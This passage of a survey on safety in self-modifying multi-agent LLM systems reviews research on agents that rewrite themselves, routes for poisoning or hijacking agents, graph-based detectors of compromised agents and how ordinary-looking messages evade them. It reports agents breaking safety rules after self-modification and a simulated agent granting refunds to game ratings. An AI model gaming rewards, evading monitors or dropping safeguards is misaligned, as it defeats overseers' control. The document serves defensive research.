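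Agents were no better at judging other people's tools. When Shao and colleagues offered them software containing hidden malicious code, the most cautious of six models refused it 7.28% of the time. An instruction to assess safety beforehand raised that rate to 69.0%.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of self-modification by pairing each agent that could modify itself with a copy that could not. The self-modifying agents rewrote their instructions, memory procedures or tools during ordinary tasks. They then completed more of the later tasks in all but one setting, but also broke safety rules that their unchanged copies followed. The researchers' procedure revised the test tasks to look for such failures, so the results show that self-modification can cause them but give little indication of how often it does.

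*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this pattern to selection, which favours capability over safety unless the score includes safety. AFlow fits this explanation because it kept the workflow that solved the most coding problems, and refusing a harmful request did not raise a workflow's score.

### Is the loss inevitable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no society of agents can continually improve itself, remain completely isolated from human input and keep its safety unchanged all at the same time.

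Their model represents safe behaviour as a probability distribution π* over possible outputs, with nearly all its weight on safe ones. In each round, the agents generate N outputs that pass their own filter, then train on them. Isolation means that the system's next state, Θₜ₊₁, depends only on its current state, Θₜ, with no fresh information about π*. A standard result in information theory then gives

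I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information, as in the privacy limits described earlier. The system's information about the safety standard cannot grow.

Wang and colleagues use sampling to explain why it should shrink. If a safe behaviour has probability q, the chance that none of N samples contains it is (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 0.001 and N = 1,000, that is about 37%. Training does not maintain a behaviour that is absent from the samples, so it becomes rarer and is more likely to be absent from later samples.

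The inequality allows its two sides to be equal, so it does not prove a loss. If π* is a single fixed standard, both sides are zero, because nothing can carry information about a quantity that never varies. The loss follows from a separate assumption about how models learn, which is that a behaviour becomes less probable when the samples contain neither it nor anything similar. This may often be true. Larger samples are also less likely to miss a behaviour. With N = 10,000, the behaviour in the example would be missing in only about 0.005% of rounds. The formal conclusion, that isolated systems "typically" degrade once training has concentrated on a narrow range of outputs, is also milder than the headline claim.

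The model covers only agents that retrain on their own output. Adding a translator or rerouting messages can be done without retraining any agent. The argument also does not rule out a fixed check outside the part that learns. For example, a rule that blocks email to unapproved addresses can keep working without new human input. Wang and colleagues themselves propose hard-coded verifiers and a return to the last safe version.

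Their evidence consists of selected conversations from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tests of two small systems running on Qwen3-8B. Over 20 rounds of self-improvement, both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. In the one that retrained its models, the average harmfulness of responses to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Results from two designs cannot establish that safety must erode in every design. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reviews many reports of declining safety but still leaves open whether a loop without human input can preserve a safety property.

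*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) examines which safety properties can hold throughout a series of different updates. The most promising candidates are limits that code can check at every update, such as which tools an agent may use.

### Splitting an overloaded agent

*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) applies such limits to a system that reorganises itself while in use. Its mechanism, ATM, detects an overloaded agent and replaces it with two specialists under a coordinator.

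ATM measures overload by adding up six weighted signals. In the hypothetical example below, the database agent has also taken on web searches, coding and writing. The example uses ATM's default weights and invented signal values on an assumed scale from 0 to 1.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Example value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue depth | Calls waiting for the agent | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
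| Context thrash | How often the system must reorganise the agent's context | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Tool errors | Share of recent tool calls that failed | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Role entropy | How evenly the agent's actions spread over different kinds of work | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Retry loops | Share of calls that repeat a tool straight after an error | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Waiting | Time spent waiting for other agents | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
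| **Overload index** | | **1.00** | | **0.46** |

If the agent only queried the database, its role entropy would be zero and the index would be 0.26. ATM sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the first 20 readings and then freezes it. Three consecutive readings above the threshold trigger a split. In an earlier version, the threshold kept adjusting to recent readings, so it rose with the load and the trigger never fired. However, if an agent is overloaded from the start, the frozen threshold will be too high.

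After the trigger, ATM goes through five steps:

1. **Split.** A language model divides the agent's tools between two child agents. Code rejects the proposal if it contains a tool the parent lacked or gives both children the same tool.
2. **Memory.** Every item in the parent's memory has a privacy level from 0 to 4. Items up to level 2 go to each child that needs them, while items at levels 3 and 4 may go to one child at most. ATM drops the rest and logs the reason.
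3. **Trial.** The old agent and the new pair both work on the next five tasks. Users receive only the old agent's answers, and a language model judges both sets.
4. **Decision.** ATM accepts the pair if it succeeds at least as often as the old agent and is either faster or exposes less sensitive data. Otherwise it discards the pair and waits five minutes before trying again. The wait doubles after each consecutive rejection, up to an hour.
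5. **Swap.** A coordinator takes over the old agent's name and address and passes work to the children. The old agent shuts down, and other agents keep writing to the same address.

Sidik and colleagues state three invariants, conditions that every change must satisfy:

- Capability monotonicity: each child's tools are a subset of its parent's, and its trust level is no higher.
- State-routing completeness: every memory item either reaches a child or appears in the log as dropped, and no item reaches more children than its privacy level allows.
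- Shadow before live: a new structure serves users only after it has run alongside the old one for at least five tasks without a lower success rate.

Code can guarantee the rule about tools, but that rule is coarse. A child with the email tool can write to anyone its parent could. The memory rule depends on correct privacy levels, which ATM assigns by matching text patterns that miss some phrasings. The published pseudocode also has a gap. If both children need a highly private item, it sends the item to neither, which satisfies the invariant but could leave both without it.

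None of the invariants requires the children to inherit their parent's checks. Under MAS-Guard, for example, the two children would start without charters.

Real tools also complicate the trial. If the old agent and the new pair both send the department summary, the recipient gets it twice. The developer could replace the email tool with an imitation during the trial, but the trial would then miss any fault that appears only with the real tool. ATM's rollback is limited too, because it only discards candidates that never served users. If the sixth task goes wrong after the swap is complete, the process has no step for restoring the old agent.

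### A random split did almost as well

Sidik and colleagues, who work for a Huawei company, tested four set-ups on their own research, coding and security tasks. They ran each combination 60 times with DeepSeek-V3, for 720 runs in all. They fixed the structure before each task began, so the experiment compares structures but does not test changing one during use.

| Set-up | Code tasks solved | Sensitive items exposed per research task | Per code task | Per security task |
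|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no guardrails | 2 of 60 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Random split, with redaction | 32 of 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Planned split, with redaction | 37 of 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Planned split, with redaction and memory routing | 29 of 60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The rise from 2 to 37 solved code tasks is too large to be due to chance, but splitting the tools at random produced most of it. The planned split solved only five more tasks than the random one, a difference that chance could easily produce. With memory routing added, the full system solved three fewer than the random split. On research and security tasks, where a single agent already succeeded at least 90% of the time, splitting the tools made little difference.

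The comparison also changes two things at once, because the single agent had no guardrails, while every split system had a filter that removed recognisable secrets, such as passport numbers. That filter explains the drop in exposure on security tasks, since even the random split reached zero. A single agent with the same filter would have been a fairer baseline. Memory routing had a separate benefit. Splitting doubled exposure on research tasks because both child agents received the same private items, and routing brought it back to 0.5. On code tasks, routing lowered exposure from 1.0 to zero.

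The search, web-page and code-running tools in these experiments were stubs that returned preset outputs and failed at a set rate. In a small test on five files of real Python code with one bug each, a single agent and a split pair both succeeded in all 15 of their trials, but the pair took almost twice as long.

The test of the live trigger used a simulator instead of a language model. The trigger fired in 25% to 55% of runs, and success then rose by 8 to 23 percentage points. But the simulator's formula made success depend on role entropy, so much of that improvement was built in. One logged run did go through the complete process, from trigger to swap.

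### Why five tasks are too few

A candidate that succeeds on 80% of tasks has a good chance of looking perfect in a five-task trial:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

ATM's rule is easier to pass than that, because the candidate only has to match the old agent on the same tasks. If the old agent succeeds 95% of the time and the two agents' errors are independent, the weaker candidate does at least as well in about 43% of trials. To pass, it must also be faster or expose less data.

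Rare safety failures are even harder to catch. A candidate that leaks data in one task out of 100 has a 95% chance of completing five tasks without a leak. A trial would need about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching a leak.

Repeated attempts add to the risk. If a system tests five different candidates, each with a 33% chance of passing when it should fail, the chance that at least one gets in is

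1 − (1 − 0.33)⁵ ≈ 86%

In *PACE* (2026), agents built on small models that accepted any change that seemed to raise their score adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run. A repeat test without random sampling found that 72% to 100% of those changes were not real improvements. Agents that required statistical evidence adopted fewer than one change per run.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) extends this approach to an unlimited series of changes by dividing a fixed error budget among them. A system might allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and so on, keeping the total within 5%. If the evidence is unclear, the system keeps its old version. The statistical components come from published work, but the paper does not prove that they remain safe when the agent proposes the changes. Such a gate also tests only what the developer measures.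 If the developer measures only task success, a change that makes agents less likely to refuse harmful requests can still pass.

Checks have to continue after a change, because a trial before a system enters service cannot catch failures that begin later. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that learned from its past cases. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

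### Roles that a system must not lose

ATM's invariants mostly limit what a new agent can gain. A changing group also has to keep certain safeguards, such as the safety lead that helped the sepsis teams.

SERO, Ge and Guo's role-changing system, addresses this with typed role cards. Each card records a role's prompt, abilities, message format and type (such as specialist or validator), and whether the role is protected. Code can check these fields without interpreting the prompt. Every change to the pool of roles must preserve five contracts, shown here with examples from the email system.

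| Contract | What the system must keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | At least one role for each required skill | An agent that can query the database |
| Communication | Compatible message formats and no loops | A summary that the notification agent can read |
| Validation | A place for a validator, if the system uses one to repair answers | A reviewer for the summary |
| Aggregation | One protected role that gives the final answer | The orchestrator |
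| Output protocol | The required format for the final answer | A confirmation that names the recipient |

During training, SERO uses a small learned controller that proposes adding a role, removing one or leaving the pool alone. SERO rules out changes that would break a contract, then runs the same task with the old and new pools. It keeps the change only if the score improves by more than a conservative threshold, and otherwise restores the old pool exactly. Each decision is based on a single task, an even shorter trial than ATM's, although the threshold filters out some lucky results.

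On separate test tasks in planning, mathematics, physics and table reading, SERO averaged 66.5% accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 61.0% for the best alternative. It led by 1.5 points with GPT-4o-mini but trailed a fixed graph of agents by 0.7 points with Qwen3-8B. Switching off role protection lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points, and switching off role changes lowered it by 0.3 to 1.5 points, so each contributed modestly.

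Ge and Guo did not test attacks or harmful requests. Their validation contract can keep a validator in the system but cannot ensure that the validator is competent or honest. A new role's card could also pass every check while the role's prompt contains an injected instruction.

### Authority outside the changing part

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) lets almost everything about an agent change except the layer that authorises its actions. An agent can load new skills, write tools, start child agents or return to a saved state, all of which can lengthen the list of actions it may request. Each request must still go through fixed code that controls the file, database or email server. That code requires a capability, room within the task's limits and budget, and any necessary approval. A separate check determines where the data may go.

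Suppose the translation agent writes itself a tool called "send report". The tool appears on the agent's list, but when it runs, it has to send email through the same operation as every other tool. The translation agent has no capability for that operation, so the runtime blocks the call.

The same separation makes rollback safer. An earlier version of an agent may have had permissions that someone has since revoked, and restoring it unchanged would bring them back. When Agent libOS starts a new agent from a saved state, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and keeps only those still valid.

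Zhang tested the runtime with 33 scripted tasks, some of which loaded skills, ran newly written tools or created child agents. All 33 succeeded, none of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorised, and the runtime refused no permitted action. When a simple wrapper around the tools replaced the runtime, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. Removing the rule that narrows child agents' permissions let through one unauthorised effect, and removing the separation between agents' memories let through two, so the evidence for these two safeguards rests on very few cases.

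The scripts tested the runtime's rules, not the model's judgement. A further 12 runs with a real model covered four kinds of work, and all were safe and completed their tasks. With so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Zhang also does not claim to prevent prompt injection. An injected instruction could still lead an agent to send a misleading message to an approved recipient.

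A fixed authority layer can also govern changes to the graph. In *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), developers declare in advance which changes an orchestrator may make. One sample specification allows up to three copies of a research agent and requires human approval before such an agent gets a tool for fetching web pages. In this design, a deterministic monitor outside the orchestrator checks every proposed change, and the orchestrator cannot alter the specification.

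Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype changed its structure during use. In a simulated emergency, the orchestrator added a coordinator for hazardous materials under a rule that allowed it. In other runs, the researchers deliberately showed every tool to every agent, and the agents proposed many actions outside their permissions. The prototype blocked all of them. The researchers present these runs as a demonstration, not a security evaluation. A script approved every request for human review.

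For the email system, a developer could specify that the orchestrator may add one translator that has no tools and no direct route to the notification agent. If the specification did not mention translators, the orchestrator could not add one until someone with separate authority changed the specification.

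## Can a detector find a compromised agent from the pattern of communication?

Limits on what an orchestrator may add do not protect against an attacker taking over an agent already in the system. In the email example, the database agent is allowed to message the orchestrator, so a hijacked database agent can send it a false figure or a harmful instruction without breaking any routing or permission rule. Another approach is to compare all the agents' messages and look for an agent that does not fit. Most of the detectors described here do this with a graph neural network, a model that takes in both the messages and the graph of who messages whom.

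### From messages to a score

First, an encoder such as Sentence-BERT converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Developers usually leave the encoder unchanged and train only the network that follows it.

The second step combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours. A simple update rule is

hᵢ′ = σ(W₁hᵢ + W₂mᵢ)

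where hᵢ is agent *i*'s vector, mᵢ is the average vector of the agents that send it messages, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a function that, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. After one update, each agent's vector reflects its direct neighbours. After a second, it also reflects their neighbours.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for how much a message concerns department statistics and one for how much it concerns passwords. (The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.) The orchestrator and the notification agent write about statistics, while a hijacked database agent asks for passwords. Suppose also that the trained weights subtract the neighbours' average from the agent's own vector. The score is the sum of the two resulting numbers.

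| Agent | Own vector | Neighbours' average | Difference | After σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Orchestrator | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Notification agent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the third step, the system isolates the agents with the highest scores, usually by cutting their links. Here it would cut off the database agent, which would stop the harmful messages but also the task, since no other agent can query the database. With a threshold of 0.4, the system would also isolate the orchestrator, which scores 0.5 only because it is next to the hijacked agent.

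The detector can apply the same weights to a graph of any size, because the dimensions of W₁ and W₂ depend on the length of the vectors, and averaging more vectors doesn't change that length. If a translation agent joins, the detector applies the same rule four times instead of three, with no retraining. This guarantees that the calculation runs, but not that the scores are accurate. A translator that writes in Portuguese may get a high score without being compromised.

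### What the detectors learn from

G-Safeguard, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, learns from runs in which researchers have labelled the attacking agents. Real attacks with labels are scarce, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train on harmless conversations alone. They create artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some agents' vectors, and teach the network to separate these from the rest. BlindGuard's input for each agent consists of the agent's own vector, its neighbours' average and the average of the whole group. If zᵢ is the network's output for agent *i* in a group of N, then

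score(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ similarity(zᵢ, zⱼ)

so the agent least like the others gets the highest score.

XG-Guard (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*) also needs no labelled attacks. It encodes individual words as well as whole messages, because a harmful instruction may occupy only a few words of an otherwise normal reply. It can highlight the words that raised the score, though it sometimes highlights punctuation. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) is designed to detect errors as well as attacks. It represents a conversation as a series of graphs over time, compresses each graph and tries to reconstruct it, then treats agents or links that it reconstructs badly as anomalous.

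### Infected agents, sources and simulated messages

Cutting off an attacker does not undo the damage if other agents have already adopted its answer. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent infected if the attacker does not control it but it has switched from a correct answer to the attacker's. In the paper's experiments, leaving infected agents untreated raised attack success after three rounds by 11% for attacks on agents' memory and by 30% for attacks through tools.

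INFA-Guard uses labelled examples to estimate whether each agent is an attacker and, separately, whether it is infected. It assumes that infection arrives through a link in the communication graph. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, INFA-Guard re-evaluates its estimates for either that agent or its neighbours. The assumption fails if a false claim reaches an agent through a channel missing from the graph, such as the unsanctioned message board in the OpenAI incident.

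INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, instead of cutting links. It also has a language model clean up the infected agents' replies. A copy is a good substitute when all the agents answer the same question and vote, but it would be a poor one in the email system. Replacing the database agent with a copy of the notification agent would leave two agents able to send email and none able to query the database.

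*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find where harmful behaviour began. It builds a graph with a node for each agent in each round, and arrows for messages and for each agent's memory of the previous round. A small network marks suspicious nodes. Starting from these, a language model trained by reinforcement learning moves through the graph one node at a time, collecting others that may belong to the same chain and deciding when to stop. A second model then judges which of the collected nodes are harmful. The sources are the harmful nodes with no arrows from other harmful nodes.

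If a poisoned database record misled the database agent in round one, the orchestrator in round two and the notification agent in round three, PropGuard should identify the database agent in round one as the source. It would clean the database result and rerun the later steps. This keeps every agent in place, but it cannot recall an email that the notification agent has already sent.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a message before any agent reads it. It adds the message's vector to the recipient's and runs a graph neural network to estimate how the message would affect the group over several rounds. A decoder trained on harmless runs then tries to reconstruct the predicted state of each agent and of the whole group. If any reconstruction error is too large, SAIGuard blocks the message, or asks the sender to write it again if the sender is healthy and an attacker altered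 the message on the way.

### How much they reduce attacks

Yan and colleagues tested four of these detectors on five attacks in four topologies (chain, tree, star and random), with agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Attack success here means the share of agents, not runs, that gave a harmful or wrong answer. The table shows unweighted averages over the 20 combinations of attack and topology.

| Defence | Response | Attack success | Runs with a correct or safe majority |
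|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41% | 60% |
| G-Safeguard | Cuts links | 21% | 80% |
| GUARDIAN | Removes anomalous agents or messages | 22% | 80% |
| INFA-Guard | Replaces attackers, cleans infected replies | 19% | 81% |
| PropGuard | Repairs the source, reruns later steps | 11% | 90% |

How a system responds after detecting a compromised agent also matters. When Yan and colleagues kept PropGuard's detection but had it cut links instead of repairing the source, the share of runs with a correct or safe majority fell by 7 to 10 percentage points on the three attacks they examined.

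Shi and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 5.4% for SAIGuard over four kinds of attack, compared with 34.6% without protection, 16.5% for XG-Guard, 17.4% for G-Safeguard and 20.3% for BlindGuard. The two sets of results are hard to combine, because the same detector performs very differently in different teams' hands. Three teams tested G-Safeguard against memory attacks drawn from the same dataset, using GPT-4o-mini and the same four kinds of topology:

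| Team | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 23% | 4% |
| Yan and colleagues | 36% | 15% |
| Shi and colleagues | 51% | 40% |

Different training data, implementations or definitions of success could explain the gap. Each team was also testing G-Safeguard as a rival to its own detector.

AUROC separately measures how well a detector ranks agents before anyone sets a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, G-Safeguard scored between 94% and 100% when it had trained on the same kind of attack, compared with 60% to 94% for BlindGuard. When G-Safeguard had trained on prompt injection but faced memory attacks, it scored only 60% to 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. Labels therefore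 help most against attacks the developer has already seen. XG-Guard narrowed the gap without using labels, scoring between 87% and nearly 100% in its own tests.

### Three attackers, three alarms

Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in every attacked run and had the detectors flag the three agents with the highest scores, as did Pan and colleagues. Shi and colleagues, who followed the same set-up, report that such tests usually use eight agents. The rule depends on knowing the number of attackers, which no operator would know. In a harmless run, it would isolate three of the eight healthy agents. With one attacker, it would isolate at least two healthy agents, and with five, it would miss at least two attackers.

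The rule makes even less sense in a group that changes size. If the group shrank from eight agents to four, flagging three would leave only one agent working.

A threshold avoids the preset number but is hard to set. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used thresholds meant to block 5% of harmless traffic, but BlindGuard blocked 12% to 30% of it and lowered the group's accuracy by as much as 10.7 points. BlindGuard's scores compare agents within a single conversation, so the right threshold may differ between conversations.

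SAIGuard sets its threshold from the reconstruction errors in harmless runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median distance of the errors from their median, so a few extreme values have little effect on it. With a median error of 0.10 and a MAD of 0.02, SAIGuard would flag errors above about 0.19. On one set of memory attacks, 98.4% of its alarms were correct and it caught 99.0% of the harmful messages.

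If three of every eight messages in the test were harmful, those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With one harmful message in 1,000, the same detector would raise about ten false alarms for every correct alarm.

The false-alarm rate may also rise as agents join, because SAIGuard flags a message if any agent's error is too large. If errors on harmless messages were independent and followed a bell curve, each agent would exceed the threshold about 0.13% of the time. The chance of at least one agent exceeding it would be about 1% with eight agents and 10% with 80. This is only a rough guide, since errors in a connected group are not independent, but it suggests that SAIGuard needs new thresholds as a system grows, even if its weights still work.

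### When the whole group drifts

Yu and colleagues also tested detectors on unsafe behaviour that did not start with a planted malicious agent, using the Agent-SafetyBench, R-Judge and AgentDojo benchmarks. For comparison, they included a test with planted attackers. The table gives AUROC, and FGLGuard is their own detector.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo | Planted attackers |
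|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained on synthetic tool attacks | 51.2% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 33.1% |
| G-Safeguard, retrained on each benchmark | 69.5% | 81.0% | 67.6% | 83.5% |
| BlindGuard | 45.6% | 27.8% | 58.4% | 78.8% |
| XG-Guard | 48.5% | 78.8% | 36.6% | 88.0% |
| FGLGuard | 72.6% | 89.5% | 68.0% | 88.3% |

BlindGuard and XG-Guard did well against planted attackers but often did no better than guessing in other runs. Yu and colleagues explain that agents in those other runs drift towards unsafe behaviour together, so none stands out. The cheating experiments described earlier suggest that a detector that isolates outliers might even remove an honest agent, because the honest agent is the outlier when nearly every other agent copies an accepted cheat. Like many voting schemes, such detectors rely on most of the group being healthy.

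Retraining G-Safeguard on each benchmark helped considerably, which suggests that its earlier weakness came more from the training data than from the network's design. FGLGuard lets several organisations train one detector without sharing their records. In live AgentDojo runs, it cut attack success from 40.1% to 23.0% without reducing performance on harmless tasks, though attacks still succeeded more than half as often as before.

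### New topologies and changing topologies

Yu and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on one topology work on another. Detectors trained on random graphs kept an AUROC of 80% to 85% on chains, trees and stars. Detectors trained on those three topologies reached only 56% to 60% on random graphs, compared with 70% for a detector trained on random graphs. Training on varied graphs therefore seems to matter. PropGuard's results fit this, since its exploring model was trained only on random graphs and still worked on the other three topologies.

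Detectors also transfer to larger groups. Zhou and colleagues applied INFA-Guard to groups of 20 and 50 agents without retraining it. After three rounds, attack success was 9.1% with 20 agents (20.9% without protection) and 9.2% with 50 agents (17.3% without protection). Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard at the same two sizes, and Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard with up to 80 agents.

All of these experiments compare one fixed structure with another. The researchers chose the agents, roles and links before each run, and only the defence changed them afterwards. None of the experiments added a legitimate agent, reassigned a role or reorganised the group partway through a task. Many attack benchmarks have the same gap.

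The designs suggest that both detectors might struggle when agents join or change roles. INFA-Guard treats a change in an agent's messages from one round to the next as a sign of infection. If the orchestrator gives the notification agent a new job, the agent's messages will change just as abruptly, and INFA-Guard might flag it by mistake. INFA-Guard also has to observe at least one round before it can judge, so an agent that joins, sends a single message and leaves could do damage before it is detected. SAIGuard can check that first message, but it learns what is normal from harmless runs, and a new role has none.

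An orchestrator could reduce false alarms by telling the detector about each approved change. The detector could then compare a translator with other translators rather than with the database agent. The record of who changed the structure and why would have to be trustworthy, because an attacker who could write to it could make an anomaly look like an approved change.

### When harmful messages resemble ordinary ones

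Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, tested G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN against harmful messages whose embeddings lay close to those of ordinary ones. They first prove that such a detector must have a blind spot. Suppose that every harmless message scores at least γ, that messages with a score of zero or more pass, and that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between vectors. Then any message within a distance of

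γ / L

from a harmless one also passes. If γ is 2 and L is 4, for example, the detector accepts everything within 0.5. Training on conspicuous attacks can widen this margin, because the detector has no need to draw a tight boundary around harmless messages.

The next table shows how accurately a group of agents running Llama-3.1-8B answers MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the average accuracy across three kinds of ordinary-looking attack.

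| Defence | No attack | Conspicuous attack | Ordinary-looking attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 42.4% | 39.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
| Token confidence | 68.0% | 62.4% | 52.7% |

Conspicuous attacks did more damage to an unprotected group than ordinary-looking ones, but G-Safeguard recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy. Against ordinary-looking attacks, G-Safeguard recovered almost nothing, and GUARDIAN lowered accuracy further. One reason is that, in two of the three ordinary-looking attacks, the embeddings of two honest agents that disagreed were on average further apart than those of an honest agent and an attacker. A detector that isolates outliers may therefore silence a correct minority.

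The failure was not equally severe for every model. Averaged over MMLU and two other benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of reasoning, accuracy under ordinary-looking attacks was:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 76.2% | 69.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 43.1% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| GUARDIAN | 33.0% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Token confidence | 62.1% | 84.2% | 77.2% |

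### Using the model's own uncertainty

The token-confidence defence ignores the meaning of a message and measures how uncertain the model was while writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability p. The entropy of that choice is

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is about 0.06 if the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, and about 1.39 if it gives four tokens 25% each. Zhang and colleagues average the highest entropies in each message and convert the result into a confidence score. The system can withhold low-confidence messages, or deliver them with their scores and tell the recipients to give them less weight.

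This helped in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and it hardly affected accuracy when there was no attack. But uncertainty is an imperfect sign of malice, because an agent can state a falsehood confidently and an honest agent may be unsure when the question is hard. The attacks were designed to evade detectors that rely on embeddings, so the results do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who also tried to appear confident. The defence also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. An outside translation service, for example, might return only text.

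### How quickly the evidence fades

Both signals weaken as agents repeat what they have read. Without filtering, the score for how well embeddings separated ordinary-looking attackers from healthy agents fell from 0.60 in the first round to 0.50 in the third, and the score for token confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.55. When the system withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the token-confidence score was still 0.75 in the third round because fewer agents had picked up the attacker's claims.

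How quickly AUROC falls depends on the topology. Zhang and colleagues recorded the first round in which it dropped below a set threshold. In the random graphs, each possible link exists with the probability shown.

| Topology | Round in which the signal dropped below the threshold | Attack success in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 18% |
| Random, 10% of links | 3 | 16% |
| Random, 30% of links | 2 | 21% |
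| Star | 2 | 22% |
| Random, 50% of links | 2 | 28% |
| Random, 70% of links | 1 | 37% |
| Random, 90% of links | 1 | 41% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 48% |

In a fully connected group, a detector has at most one round before the signal drops below the threshold, and in a chain it has up to three. These topologies stayed fixed during each run, but if the pattern holds for changing systems, an orchestrator that adds links shortens the time available for detection. The orchestrator could start with few links and add more only after the detector has checked the first round, though this would also slow the spread of correct information.

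### Do these detectors notice ordinary faults?

Most of these detectors were trained to find attackers, but an agent can also fail without being attacked. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested adapted versions of G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN on runs that succeeded or failed naturally, including 376 runs of coding agents. In the graphs it used, each node was a step in a run rather than an agent, and the adapted GUARDIAN lacked parts of the original. The experiment therefore evaluates the general approach rather than the published programs.

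Both versions detected failed coding runs better than chance, but neither measurably beat a simpler method. G-Safeguard's AUROC averaged 82.4%, compared with 81.9% for a basic statistical model that used hand-chosen features such as the number of steps. Among methods that needed no labels, GUARDIAN scored 76.7%, and a standard outlier detector that ignored the graph scored 76.5%. On 660 runs from tau-bench, where agents use tools to help users, no method scored above 66.5%.

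Much of the signal in the coding runs came from their length, because failed runs tended to be shorter. Information about how steps depended on one another seemed to add 14.7 points of AUROC when the researchers assumed a straight-line relationship between length and failure. When they allowed a curved relationship, the gain fell to −0.5 points (95% interval −2.6 to 1.5). The dependency graph may still contain useful information about faults, but this test could not detect it.

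Finding the step that caused a failure is harder. On 126 failed runs with human labels, the best method based on the structure of the run picked the decisive step 21.1% of the time, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. GPT-5.5, which read the text of each run, picked it 45.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which scored between 45% and 50%.

Some faults are probably invisible to any detector that relies on embeddings. If the translation agent turns "1,250 employees" into "1,520 employees", a text encoder will produce nearly the same embedding for both sentences, and the agent may give the wrong figure with full confidence. Ordinary code that compares the figures in the translation with those in the original would catch the error.

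## What happens when messages are lost, late or incomplete?

Code can compare the figures in a translation with those in the original only if both texts arrive. Agents often run on separate computers and reach their tools over a network, so a message may arrive late, twice, incomplete or not at all. Waiting for these faults to happen naturally would take too long, so researchers use fault injection. They run a task normally, run it again with a deliberate fault at a chosen point, and compare the two runs.

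Ordinary software has established defences against these faults. A checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents, reveals damage, and a timer reveals that an expected reply has not come. A program reports an error if it needs five fields and receives only three. This last check doesn't work on natural language, which has no fixed number of fields. Suppose the database agent reports averages for five departments, one per sentence, but only the first three sentences arrive. They still make sense, so the orchestrator has no reason to suspect that any are missing. It summarises three departments, and every later agent treats the summary as complete.

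A late message may only slow the system down, though possibly by a lot. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds, which suggests that a few very long runs account for most of the average increase. Since the delay did not change the message's text, some of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs.

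### Faults at three points in a workflow

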